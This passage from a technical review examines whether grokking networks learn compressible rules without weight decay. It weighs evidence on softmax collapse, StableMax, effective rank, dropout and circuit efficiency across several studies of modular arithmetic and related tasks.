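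A rough calculation suggests why. With ten classes, the empty network can do no better than guess, which gives a loss of $\ln 10\approx2.30$ per random label, so memorising a label can reduce the loss by at most that much. At a noise level of $\alpha=0.01$, each weight adds 2.94 to the penalty, so memorising lowers the total only if the network needs fewer than 0.78 such weights per label. The memorising network that Li and colleagues trained in a random subspace needed 3.8 parameters per label. Noisier weights add a smaller penalty, but they also store less information.

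In a standard Bayesian version of this objective, the loss plus the penalty is the length of a code for the labels. No code for random labels can beat the counting bound on average, and the empty network already reaches that bound by guessing, so removing every weight is the best possible outcome. The argument doesn't strictly cover this method, because the method's prior over the weights is not a proper probability distribution, but the result fits the argument well.

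An L1 penalty behaves differently because the experimenter can choose its strength $\mu$. Suppose the loss is an average over the training examples, so that the empty network again costs 2.30, and suppose a memorising network has a training loss near zero and absolute weights that add up to $S$. The memoriser costs about $\mu S$, which makes it better than the empty network whenever

$$\mu < \frac{2.30}{S}.$$

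If $S$ is 20,000, this means a $\mu$ below about 0.0001. A weak L1 penalty can therefore leave a sparse network that memorises, while a strong one can drive all the weights to zero.

None of these five studies trained a network with an L1 penalty on random labels. The closest evidence is still Nakhleh and Nowak's experiment, but it used only ten random labels, which is too few to show how sparse a deep network trained with an L1 penalty would have to be before it could no longer memorise thousands of them.

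## What happens to grokking when weight decay is removed?

If learning a rule is enough to make weights compressible, a network that learns a rule without any weight penalty should still compress well. One way to look for such a network is to repeat a grokking run that ends in the Fourier algorithm, but with the weight decay $\lambda$ set to zero.

When Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer without weight decay, it memorised its training pairs and never generalised. They also looked for early signs of the Fourier algorithm using the excluded loss, which is the training loss after the waves at the network's key frequencies are removed from its logits. If the network uses those waves to answer its training pairs, removing them raises the loss. With weight decay, the excluded loss began to rise after about 1,400 epochs, thousands of epochs before test accuracy improved. Without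 weight decay, it did not rise in the run they show, so the network had apparently not started to build the algorithm. Yunis repeated their experiment and also found no grokking without enough weight decay.

Three later papers nevertheless report networks that generalise without it. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, changed the loss function. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained networks to imitate one that had already generalised. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained on 80% of all possible pairs. The table compares the main runs without weight decay, all on modular addition:

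| Study | Network and optimiser | Training fraction | Did it generalise? | Norm and rank | Fourier algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer, AdamW | 30% | No | – | No sign of it |
| Yunis | One-layer transformer | As in the row above | No | Rank stayed high | – |
| Prieto and colleagues, usual loss | Fully connected, AdamW | 40% | No | – | – |
| Prieto and colleagues, new loss | Fully connected, AdamW | 40% | Yes, after a delay | Norm rose | Few frequencies in the output layer |
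| Singh and colleagues, no teacher | One-layer transformer, Adam | 30% | Not in 15,000 steps | – | – |
| Singh and colleagues, with a teacher | One-layer transformer, Adam | 20% and 30% | Yes | Norm rose | – |
| Hwang and Park | Fully connected, two layers | 80% | Yes, perhaps at once | – | – |
| Yunis, more data | Apparently the same transformer | 90% | Yes | Rank fell | – |

### Softmax collapse

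A classifier usually turns its logits $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer $y$:

$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose that in addition modulo 113 the right answer's logit is $g$ higher than that of each of the 112 wrong answers. The loss is then $\ln(1+112\,e^{-g})$, which is always above zero in exact arithmetic. But computers round. The common float32 format keeps 24 binary digits, so adding a number smaller than about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once $g$ reaches roughly 17 to 21, depending on the order in which the computer adds the terms, the wrong answers no longer change the sum and the computed loss is exactly zero.

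Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The right answer's logit then gets no gradient from that training example. The wrong answers' logits still get tiny gradients, but these are not enough to keep the network learning. To show this, Prieto and colleagues cut off the gradient to the right answers after epoch 6,000 in a network that was on its way to generalising. It stopped improving on the test set, much as a network does in an ordinary run without weight decay.

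The main network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 200 units. Trained on 40% of the pairs without weight decay, it stayed at chance on the test set. With larger training fractions, it began to generalise, then stopped as more of the training examples collapsed. It generalised further when the softmax was computed in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits and collapses only at a lead of about 37 to 41. Even with float64, the run with 40% of the pairs did not generalise.

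The leads grow this large because a network that already answers every training pair correctly can lower its loss by scaling up its logits. In a ReLU network without biases and with $L$ layers of weights, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$. With three layers, making every weight 10% larger raises a lead of 10 to 13.3 and cuts the loss from 0.005 to 0.0002 without changing any answers. Making them 26% larger instead doubles the lead to 20, which is about enough for collapse in float32.

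After Prieto and colleagues' networks had fitted the training set, the updates to the output layer pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9, and so made them larger. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. Weight decay counters it by shrinking the weights. They argue that the main role of weight decay in grokking is to prevent this growth and the rounding errors that follow from it.

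A network that had fitted random labels could lower its loss in the same way, so without a penalty the norm tends to grow whatever the network has learned. A large norm in a run without weight decay is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, just as a small norm in a run with weight decay is weak evidence of a clean algorithm.

Softmax collapse could explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained stalled without weight decay, but they did not test this. The software can also affect how long a network keeps learning. Prieto and colleagues found that a simple reimplementation of one standard PyTorch function kept networks learning after the loss had reached exactly zero, apparently because of a quirk in how PyTorch computed the gradients.

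### Grokking with a different loss

To avoid the collapse, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that changes more slowly:

$$s(z)=\begin{cases} z+1 & \text{if } z\ge 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-z} & \text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

This modified softmax is called StableMax. If the right answer's logit is 10 and the other 112 are −10, the softmax loss is about $2\times10^{-7}$, but StableMax gives the right answer a probability of only 52%. Even with logits of 100 and −100, the StableMax loss is 0.011. The logits would have to reach about 4,100 and −4,100 before float32 rounding removed the wrong answers from the sum.

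The same fully connected network grokked when trained with StableMax on 40% of the pairs without weight decay, even though the norm of its weights increased substantially during training. Prieto and colleagues conclude that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm.

They also wrote an optimiser, ⊥Grad, that removes the part of the gradient $g$ pointing along the current weights $\theta$:

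$$g_\perp = g-\frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta.$$

With plain SGD and no momentum, each step is then at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras, such a step can only increase the norm:

$$\|\theta-\eta g_\perp\|^2=\|\theta\|^2+\eta^2\|g_\perp\|^2.$$

A one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 with the SGD version of ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without weight decay and without first overfitting.

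These runs come close to the case we are looking for, a network that has learned a rule without a penalty. They also provide some evidence that the rule leaves a compressible pattern in the weights. Prieto and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the output layer of a network that had grokked addition with StableMax, and found it concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. They describe this evidence as "very superficial". The network probably uses something like the Fourier algorithm, but this has not been confirmed, because Prieto and colleagues, unlike Nanda and colleagues, did not remove any frequencies to check that the network depends on them. They also didn't measure the network's rank or description length.

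Softmax collapse may not be the only reason networks need weight decay. StableMax changes the rounding, but it also makes the loss fall much more slowly as the logits grow. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards probabilities slightly below 1, also prevented the collapse, but the network did not fully generalise. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to a separate bias that label smoothing introduces.

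### Learning from a network that has already grokked

Singh and colleagues conclude that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors, but one of their results gives another reason to doubt this. They used StableMax throughout, so softmax collapse should not have been a problem. A one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs without weight decay still did not grok within 15,000 iterations, while the same transformer did grok with a weight decay of 1. Either weight decay does something besides preventing the collapse, or the run without it was too short.

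The networks that generalised without weight decay all had a teacher network. Singh and colleagues first trained a transformer, the teacher, on 35% of the pairs modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a second transformer, the student, on addition or subtraction modulo 107, with a loss that also rewarded matching the teacher's output probabilities. The student grokked with or without weight decay. With only 20% of the pairs, students still generalised, but networks without a teacher did not, even after 30,000 iterations and regardless of weight decay. Weight decay did make the students generalise better.

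Singh and colleagues report that the norm increased in all their experiments, including those in which the networks grokked. This supports the claim that a network can generalise while its norm rises. It is weaker evidence that a network can find the rule without a penalty, because the teacher had already found it. The student trained on different sums, but the teacher's probabilities may have given the student some of the structure it would otherwise have had to discover.

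### Is there a norm threshold?

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about the norm. They trained networks on 20% of the pairs modulo 97 and recorded the root-mean-square size of the weights (the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of weights). In five runs with networks of width 512, this value was $0.0219\pm0.0032$ when test accuracy reached 99%. The delay between fitting the training set and generalising was 180,000 steps for a network with ReLU units and only 26,000 for one with GELU units (a smoother relative of ReLU), but both generalised at almost the same value. Manir and Rupa suggest that a network can learn the rule only once its norm falls below a threshold set by its width.

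The five values range from 0.0160 to 0.0254, each from a single run. They look closer together than the L2 norms would, because the transformers have nearly three times as many weights as the fully connected networks. The L2 norms, calculated from the layer sizes that Manir and Rupa give, are about 24 for each of the three fully connected networks and about 29 and 46 for the two transformers.

A more serious problem is that every run used weight decay. The norm fell throughout training, so anything that happened late happened at a low norm. It is therefore impossible to tell from these runs whether the low norm caused the networks to generalise or just happened to be present when they did. In the StableMax runs of Prieto and colleagues, the networks generalised even though the norm rose.

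A weaker version of the claim could still be defended, in which the threshold is only an upper limit and a network that starts below it does not need weight decay to get there. A smaller network of width 256 generalised at 0.0695, so the threshold seems to be higher for narrower networks. The networks of Prieto and colleagues were only 200 units wide, so they might have started below their own threshold and stayed there as the norm rose.

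The same paper offers better evidence that weight decay matters in its setup. Manir and Rupa varied $\lambda$ in a fully connected network trained with SGD and measured the delay between fitting the training set and generalising:

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps | $\lambda\times$ delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
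| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |

The last column hardly changes, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the delay. At $\lambda=0.00001$ the delay should then be about two million steps, five times the length of the runs. Manir and Rupa treat the failure to grok at this strength as the lower edge of a narrow range in which grokking occurs, but the network may have needed more time.

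Nanda and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their transformer grokked after about 20,000 epochs with $\lambda=0.3$, 5,000 to 10,000 with $\lambda=1$ and 3,000 with $\lambda=3$. (One passage in their paper has the wrong $\lambda$ for the first and last figures, which contradicts the paper's own conclusion that less weight decay means slower grokking.) If we allow for step size and momentum, weight decay alone would shrink an unused weight to less than 1% of its size over these periods in both experiments. This fits the idea that a network generalises only after weight decay has removed most of what it memorised. However, stronger weight decay does not always shorten the delay. In Manir and Rupa's own transformers, the delay was longer at $\lambda=2$ than at $\lambda=0.5$.

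If the delay is inversely proportional to $\lambda$, it becomes infinite at $\lambda=0$, which is consistent with the failed runs without weight decay. But the relationship holds only for runs in which weight decay causes the change. A different loss, a different optimiser or more training data may allow the network to learn the rule through another mechanism.

### Larger training fractions

Hwang and Park's run without weight decay relied on more data. Their two-layer network trained on 80% of the pairs for modular addition and reached perfect test accuracy. They conclude that symmetries of the task, such as $a+b=b+a$, drive generalisation, and that weight decay isn't necessary for it.

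It is doubtful whether a network trained without weight decay on 80% of the pairs is grokking when it generalises, because it may learn the rule before it has memorised much. With weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' transformer generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs.

With more training data, a network has more answers to memorise, but the rule stays the same size. For addition modulo 113, a list of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits at 30% of the pairs and about 70,000 at 80%. A network might therefore learn the rule even without a penalty, because the rule is easier to learn than so many separate answers. Prieto and colleagues also made memorising harder, but without adding data. Their network normally receives each number as a list of 112 zeros and a single 1. When they replaced this list with a random code of 14 binary digits, the network generalised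 without regularisation, and its training and test accuracy rose together.

A high training fraction also makes the test easier. If a network has memorised 80% of the pairs and treats $a+b$ and $b+a$ alike, it can answer about 80% of the test pairs by recalling the answers to the same pairs in reverse order. Hwang and Park's network got all the test pairs right, so it must have learned more than this shortcut. But an accuracy of 80% or even 90% at such fractions would be weak evidence that a network had learned to add.

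In Hwang and Park's account, a network first memorises, then learns the symmetries of the task and generalises, and only then arranges its internal representations into a simple geometric pattern. They attribute most of this last stage to weight decay, including the low rank of the embedding. On this view, a network trained without weight decay could still learn the rule, but its weights would be much less compressible.

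### Does the rank still fall?

Yunis tested this more directly by tracking the effective rank (unexponentiated, divided by the rank) during grokking. With weight decay, it fell in all the weight matrices just as the validation loss dropped, both in the one-layer transformer and in a 12-layer fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. Without weight decay, in the standard setting, the network neither generalised nor developed low-rank weights. This comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because the network without weight decay had not learned the rule either.

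He then removed weight decay but trained on 90% of the data. This time the network generalised, and its effective rank still fell as it did. No penalty acted on the weights, so this is the best evidence here that learning a rule can by itself make weights more compressible.

A falling rank is compatible with the rising norms in other runs without weight decay. Suppose a layer starts with 113 singular values of 1, and the rule needs ten directions, as it did in the output matrices of Nanda and colleagues. The layer can come to favour those ten in two ways:

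| | L2 norm | Effective rank (exponentiated) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.6 | 113 |
| Ten grow to 20, the rest stay at 1 | 64 | 42 |
| Ten grow to 2, the rest fade to 0 | 6.3 | 10 |

In the second row, the layer has learned the rule without a penalty. Its norm is six times as large as at the start, so it is less compressible by that measure, but learning the rule has lowered its effective rank from 113 to 42. In the third row, weight decay has also removed the random weights that the rule doesn't need, which lowers the rank further, to 10. Yunis does not report how far the rank fell in his run with 90% of the data, so it is unclear how much of the fall in real networks would come from the rule and how much from the penalty.

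At such a high training fraction, a network probably fits the training set and generalises at nearly the same time, so the rank in Yunis's experiment could have fallen because the network was fitting its data rather than because it had found a rule. Yunis also observed that effective rank generally falls during training in image, speech and language networks, where the largest singular values grow fastest, so some of the drop may be a normal effect of training. Training the same network on 90% of the pairs with shuffled answers, again without weight decay, would test this. If the rank fell just as far, a rule could not explain the drop. His experiments with random labels on photographs suggest that the rank would fall less, but modular addition may be different.

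Description length would be a better measure than rank here. DeMoss and colleagues found that their unregularised networks stayed complex by this measure, but those networks never generalised, so the comparison has the same flaw as Yunis's in the standard setting. Applying the same compressor to the StableMax networks of Prieto and colleagues would avoid this flaw, because those networks generalised without weight decay, long after they had fitted their training data.

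## Can the same algorithm sit in weights that compress well or badly?

If the algorithm alone determined how well a network's weights compress, networks that carry out the same algorithm would all compress about equally well. One test is to train several networks on the same task in different ways, check that they have learned the same algorithm, and compare how well their weights compress. Another is to keep training a single network after it has learned the algorithm and see whether its weights become more compressible.

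### Grokked and steadily trained networks

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, compared networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily, with test accuracy rising soon after training accuracy. They switched between the two by multiplying the random starting weights by a constant $w_0$, while keeping the data, architecture and weight decay the same. Large starting weights led to grokking and small ones to steady learning.

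The first task was addition modulo 113, which a network with a single hidden layer of 512 ReLU units learned from 70% of the pairs. In the second, a small convolutional network classified a 16 × 16 grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down (the Ising model from physics), as being in its ordered or disordered phase. Grokked and steadily trained networks solved this second task using the same feature. In both, nearly every neuron in the final layer tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring magnets point in opposite directions.

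For addition, they took the Fourier transform of each neuron's weights and measured how strongly it concentrates on a few waves:

$$\frac{\sum_\nu x_\nu^4}{\left(\sum_\nu x_\nu^2\right)^2},$$

where $x_\nu$ is the strength of wave $\nu$. A neuron that uses a single wave scores 1, and one that uses a sine and a cosine equally scores 0.5. Random weights score about $3/113\approx0.03$. The grokked networks averaged 0.43 and the steadily trained ones 0.53, so in both cases most neurons dealt with a single frequency. This is good evidence that the networks use the same features, though they could still combine them differently.

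To measure compressibility, Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest share $p$ of the weights in each layer to zero and recorded the test accuracy $A(p)$. They then averaged over all values of $p$:

$$c=\frac{1}{1-\int_0^1 A(p)\,dp}.$$

If a network kept perfect accuracy until 80% of its weights were removed and then failed completely, $c$ would be 5. Failing at 95% would give 20 and failing at 96% would give 25, so the score is very sensitive when few weights remain.

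Grokked addition networks all compressed about equally well, whatever the size of their starting weights, but steadily trained ones compressed better the smaller their starting weights were. The best of these reached a compressibility of 25. Such a network needed only 5% of its weights to keep an accuracy of 95%. The abstract of *Grokking vs. Learning* describes this compressibility as five times what grokking achieved, but the body of the paper compares it with the best result under weaker weight decay.

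The 25-fold figure doesn't support the reading that one algorithm was stored with very different efficiency. Reaching it required ten times as much weight decay as the main experiments used, and at that strength the average concentration on single frequencies fell by almost a factor of ten. Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that the Fourier representation was breaking down. When weight decay was raised a further 30%, the networks learned nothing.

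The average may instead be low because it counts all 512 neurons equally, including any that weight decay has almost silenced. If 5% of the neurons still scored 0.5 and the rest held only random remnants, the average would be about 0.05, also roughly a tenth of its usual value. In that case, a small Fourier network would have survived among hundreds of dead neurons, and the zeros would come mostly from the penalty. Removing individual frequencies from the logits, as Nanda and colleagues did with their transformer, could show whether the network still depended on them.

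The main experiments, which used weaker decay, don't hold the algorithm perfectly fixed either. Among the steadily trained networks, those that pruned best were also less concentrated on single frequencies. This makes sense because a sampled cosine wave has no zeros, so a neuron that stores one cleanly has few weights that can be pruned. When Manning-Coe and colleagues raised the batch size from 64 to 200, the steadily trained networks lost their advantage in compressibility and no longer differed from the grokked ones in concentration. The Ising networks showed no clear relationship between starting weights and compressibility. How well a network prunes therefore seems to depend on the combination of batch size, weight decay and starting weights rather than on whether it grokked.

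### Dropout instead of weight decay

A clearer case comes from Nanda and colleagues, who replaced weight decay in some of their transformers with dropout on the MLP units, at rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. All three runs at 0.2 and all three at 0.5 grokked. The table compares these six networks with 21 networks trained with weight decay, which vary in depth, modulus and training fraction:

| | Weight decay | Dropout 0.2 | Dropout 0.5 |
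|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, embedding | 0.55–0.80 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.20–0.26 |
| Gini coefficient, output matrices | 0.68–0.91 | 0.45–0.46 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Number of key frequencies | 2–5 | 8–9 | 5–7 |
| Logit variance the Fourier algorithm explains | 64–99% | 71–74% | 86–89% |

The Fourier algorithm explains most of what the dropout networks compute, but their embeddings are spread over many more waves than those of any network trained with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks needed more training and that dropout makes a network keep spare copies of what it has learned.

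Too little training could explain the networks with a dropout of 0.2, whose test loss was still between 0.2 and 0.45. It's less convincing for two of the networks with a dropout of 0.5. Their test loss was below $10^{-8}$, lower than that of any network trained with weight decay, but the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were only 0.25 and 0.26.

A small calculation shows how this can happen without any change in the algorithm. Suppose that an embedding uses six frequencies, or 12 of its 113 waves, and that the other 101 are equally weak. The Gini coefficient is then the share of the total strength in the 12 strong waves, minus the 12/113 they would have if all the waves were equal:

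| Strength of the 12 waves relative to the rest | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0 |
| 5 times | 0.27 |
| 100 times | 0.82 |

A network can therefore use the same six frequencies and score 0.27 or 0.82, depending on how much of its random starting weights remains. Weight decay removes these leftover weights, whereas dropout doesn't shrink unused weights directly. The number of frequencies matters much less, since the last row would give 0.80 with three frequencies instead of six. Nobody has checked whether leftover starting weights explain the dropout results, but they would produce about the right numbers.

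The dropout networks are nearly an example of a rule learned without a penalty on the weights, and by this measure they compress badly. Yunis's network without weight decay suggests the opposite, since its effective rank fell as it generalised on 90% of the data. The two results are compatible if learning the rule adds a few strong directions and weight decay removes the rest.

A high Gini coefficient doesn't guarantee a better fit to the algorithm, either. One network trained with weight decay on 80% of the pairs had a coefficient of 0.62 for its embedding and 0.80 for its output matrices, but its two key frequencies explained only 64% of the variance in its logits. The share explained was higher in several dropout networks with far less concentrated weights.

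### Compression after generalisation

The relationship between the algorithm and how well the weights compress also depends on when one measures it. In the single-author preprint *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) kept training small networks long after they had generalised. Most of the runs used a fully connected network on addition or multiplication modulo 59. Truong measured the embedding's effective rank (exponentiated, and computed from squared singular values) when test accuracy reached 90% and again at the end of training.

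In one set of runs, weight decay acted freely. In another, Truong held the norm of all the weights fixed throughout training, at $\rho$ times the value at which an ordinary run grokked. These are some of the results:

| Run | Rank when it generalised | Final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, fixed norm, fastest runs | 50 | 7 |
| Addition, fixed norm, $\rho=1.05$ | 48 | 12 |
| Addition, fixed norm, slowest runs | 10 | 4 |
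| Addition, fixed norm, $\rho=1.00$ | 46 | 42 |
| Addition, free weight decay | 37 | 18 |
| Multiplication, free weight decay | 35 | 18 |
| Parity, free weight decay | 23 | 3 |

Truong concludes that a reading taken at the transition is three to five times too high, although some examples in the table fall outside that range. With a fixed norm, the rank took a median of 18,000 further steps to settle for networks trained on addition and 17,000 for those trained on multiplication, about as long as the networks had needed to generalise. The rather low threshold of 90% test accuracy doesn't account for most of this delay, since the medians were 20,000 and 19,500 steps when counted from 99%.

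A network can thus answer nearly every test question correctly while its embedding still has most of its possible rank of 59. The run with $\rho=1.00$ stayed in this state, with accuracy levelling off near 99% and rank never falling much below 42. The runs that reached perfect accuracy finished with different ranks, from about 12 at $\rho=1.05$ to about 4 in the slowest runs.

The algorithm may explain part of that last difference. Each frequency in the Fourier algorithm needs a sine and a cosine, so an embedding that uses two frequencies equally has an effective rank of 4, and one that uses six equally has an effective rank of 12. Truong doesn't report which frequencies the networks used. But the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay used two to five, so networks can run the same algorithm with more or fewer frequencies.

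Holding the total norm fixed still pushes the network to shrink weights it doesn't need, because the weights it does need can grow only if others shrink. These runs therefore show that rank can fall without a fall in the norm, but not that it would fall without any constraint on the weights.

A stronger penalty does not always give a lower rank. With free weight decay on the two modular tasks, stronger decay left the embedding with a *higher* final rank. In some runs with the weakest decay, the rank settled at about 22 after the network generalised, then dropped to about 4 much later, while the norm of the weights roughly doubled. Those networks had become more compressible if measured by effective rank, but less compressible if measured by norm.

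Measures based on zeros show yet another pattern. Manning-Coe and colleagues found that in all of their addition runs, networks were easiest to prune shortly after generalising. With further training, the Fourier structure became cleaner as neurons concentrated more on single frequencies, but the weights became harder to prune. In the grokked networks, compressibility peaked at 67% above its final value.

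### How LayerNorm changes the timing

Yunis reported that low-rank weights appeared just as the validation loss dropped. Truong presents the long delay as a correction, but another of Truong's experiments suggests that both can be right for different architectures. It measured the share of the total fall in rank that had happened by the time a network generalised,

$$\frac{r_{\text{start}}-r_{\text{grok}}}{r_{\text{start}}-r_{\text{final}}},$$

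in three kinds of network under free weight decay:

| Network | Share of compression done by then |
|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 |
| Fully connected network | 0.66 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 |

The two transformers differed only in whether they had LayerNorm, a step that rescales each vector inside the network to a standard mean and spread. In the one without it, most of the compression came before or during the transition, as Yunis also found. Yunis had repeated the experiment of Nanda and colleagues, whose transformer has no LayerNorm, so his result conflicts less with Truong's than it first appears to.

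Truong suggested that LayerNorm might let the network answer correctly before its embedding has been compressed, because it makes the size of an input vector irrelevant. In a test specified in advance, Truong added a step that standardised only the size of the embedding vectors. The share stayed at 0.90, so insensitivity to size isn't enough to delay compression, and the cause remains unknown.

These three-way comparisons used few random starts and at most 60,000 steps, so the exact shares are uncertain. In longer runs of the transformer without LayerNorm, the rank at the transition was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. Several of those runs never generalised, and Truong excluded them.

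LayerNorm changes how the network processes its inputs but not the rule it has to learn. Two networks could therefore have equally good test accuracy at the transition and very different ranks. Truong tracked accuracy and rank but did not check whether the networks used the same algorithm before and after the rank fell.

### Brackets and commands

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, also a single-author preprint, Xu (2026) found late compression on two tasks that don't involve modular arithmetic. In the Dyck task, a transformer trained on only 50 strings of brackets has to give the nesting depth at each position. In SCAN, a larger transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained both models with AdamW and a weight decay of 1.

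Xu followed the singular values of the query matrix in one attention layer. In the Dyck network, the three largest started at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. After 20,000 steps, the largest in one run was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001, so the matrix had almost reached rank 1. Yet the network had passed 95% test accuracy after 600 steps. In all six runs that generalised, three on each task, the gap between the two largest singular values was still small when test accuracy passed 95%, and it kept growing long afterwards.

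Six runs without weight decay showed very little separation:

| | Gap at the start | Largest gap with weight decay | Largest gap without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 0.03 | 1.89 | 0.14 |
| SCAN | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.033 |

Xu concludes that weight decay reduces the rank of a network that has already generalised, and that a network doesn't need low rank before it can generalise. The timing supports the second conclusion. The runs without weight decay are weaker evidence for the first, because none of them generalised, so they lacked the rule as well as weight decay. Switching weight decay off only after a network had generalised would remove weight decay but keep the rule.

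The speed of weight decay may explain much of the timing. After $t$ steps, about $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of a weight that gets no gradient remains, which gives these shares at the moment of generalisation:

| Task | $\eta\lambda$ | Steps to generalise | Share of an unused weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 0.001 | 600–1,400 | 55–25% |
| SCAN | 0.0001 | 2,500–4,000 | 78–67% |
| Addition modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.001 | about 10,000 | 0.005% |

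The Dyck and SCAN networks generalised before weight decay had removed what they did not need, so most of the compression had to come later. In the addition network, unused weights would have vanished long before the transition, and weight decay could remove the memorised answers once the Fourier algorithm could replace them.

This is only a rough guide, because few weights in a real network get no gradient at all. But it fits Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, in which one singular value outgrew the others *before* the networks generalised. It also suggests that the order of the two events depends partly on training settings. A task that takes ten times as long to learn at the same $\eta\lambda$ gives weight decay ten times as long to act.

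### Does compression cause generalisation?

The Fourier algorithm starts to form before the sharpest compression, so even when compression comes before or together with generalisation, it may not be the cause. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the network was building the algorithm from about epoch 1,400, but the Gini coefficients rose sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Until then, the algorithm was taking shape in weights that did not look clean. Truong cites a similar result by Sivasankar, in which a measure of Fourier structure reached its final level about 1,700 steps before the network generalised.

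Xu also tried to change the timing of generalisation by intervening on the commutator defect rather than on rank. The defect measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters, and it rose before generalisation in almost every run. To raise it, Xu pushed the weights once in a chosen direction or repeatedly added noise. To suppress it, Xu removed or penalised the part of each update that lay outside the few directions in which the weights had moved during an ordinary run.

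On the Dyck task, the single push cut the time to generalise from 2,900 steps to about 1,500, and removing the outside part of each update raised it to about 4,500. Ordinary runs with other random starts took up to 7,500 steps, so at least the slowdown is within the range of chance variation. On SCAN, added noise brought generalisation forward to about 8,500 steps, while the single push kept the network from generalising within the time allowed. Xu describes the gain from noise as 32% over the fastest ordinary run, but that run took about 9,500 steps, so the gain is closer to 11%.

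In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, suppressing the outside part of the updates prevented grokking, and raising the defect had no effect. The most consistent finding across the three tasks is that a network generalises more slowly, or not at all, if it can move only in the directions it has mostly used so far. This restricts the path that training takes through the space of all weights. A network can move along a single direction in that space and still end with full-rank weight matrices, so the experiments do not establish that low-rank weights help a network generalise.

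## Does the penalty also help to select the algorithm?

If a network can implement a rule with a smaller weight norm than it needs to memorise the answers, weight decay could be the reason the network learns the rule at all. Small weights would then be some evidence of a rule, even though the penalty made them small.

### The cheaper circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turn this idea into a theory of grokking. They assume that a network can contain two circuits, or internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits. One carries out the rule and the other memorises the training answers. Both answer the training examples correctly, and the network adds their logits together. The softmax loss pushes both circuits to grow, while weight decay pushes both to shrink. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits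 from a small norm. The more efficient circuit should end up stronger, because it lowers the loss more per unit of norm.

Because logits grow as the $\kappa$-th power of the weights in a ReLU network with $\kappa$ layers and no biases, a circuit that needs a norm of $P$ to produce a logit of 1 needs $Pw^{1/\kappa}$ to produce a logit of $w$. If the rule ($G$) and the memoriser ($M$) use separate weights, their squared norms add up, and weight decay penalises

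$$P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\kappa}+P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\kappa}.$$

Suppose the two logits have to add up to 9. With two layers the exponents are 1, so the penalty is smallest when the whole logit comes from the circuit with the smaller $P$. With $\kappa=1.2$, $P_G=1$ and $P_M=2$, it is smallest when 8 comes from the rule and 1 from the memoriser. These values of $\kappa$, $P_G$ and $P_M$ come from a small simulation in which Varma and colleagues replaced both circuits with lookup tables of adjustable strength. The simulation grokked when the rule had a smaller penalty than the memoriser for the same logit but was slower to learn. When they raised $P_G$ to 4, which gave the rule the larger penalty, the test loss never fell.

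With more than two layers, the solution with the smallest norm again uses only one circuit, but training may not reach it. The exponent is below 1, so a new circuit at first needs a lot of norm to produce very little logit. A network that has only memorised could stay that way even if the rule would eventually need less norm.

The theory also has to explain why the rule should need a smaller weight norm than memorising. Varma and colleagues consider what happens when one example is added to the training set. A network that has learned the rule already gets the new example right, so its weights don't have to change, whereas a memorising network has to increase its norm to fit it. The norm needed to memorise therefore grows with the training set, while the norm needed for the rule does not. Memorising a handful of examples probably takes less norm than the rule, so there should be a critical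 dataset size above which weight decay favours the rule.

### How the norm grows with the data

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with AdamW. They used random labels to get networks that only memorised. To get networks that only used the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the norm of the logits came from the waves of the Fourier algorithm. They varied the number of examples, the weight decay and the random initialisation, then compared networks that gave the right answer a logit of about the same size.

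The weight norm rose with the number of examples in the networks that memorised, but stayed flat in those that used the rule. Unlike the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues, these runs varied weight decay and measured its effect on the weights, though only on their norm and not on their rank or share of zeros.

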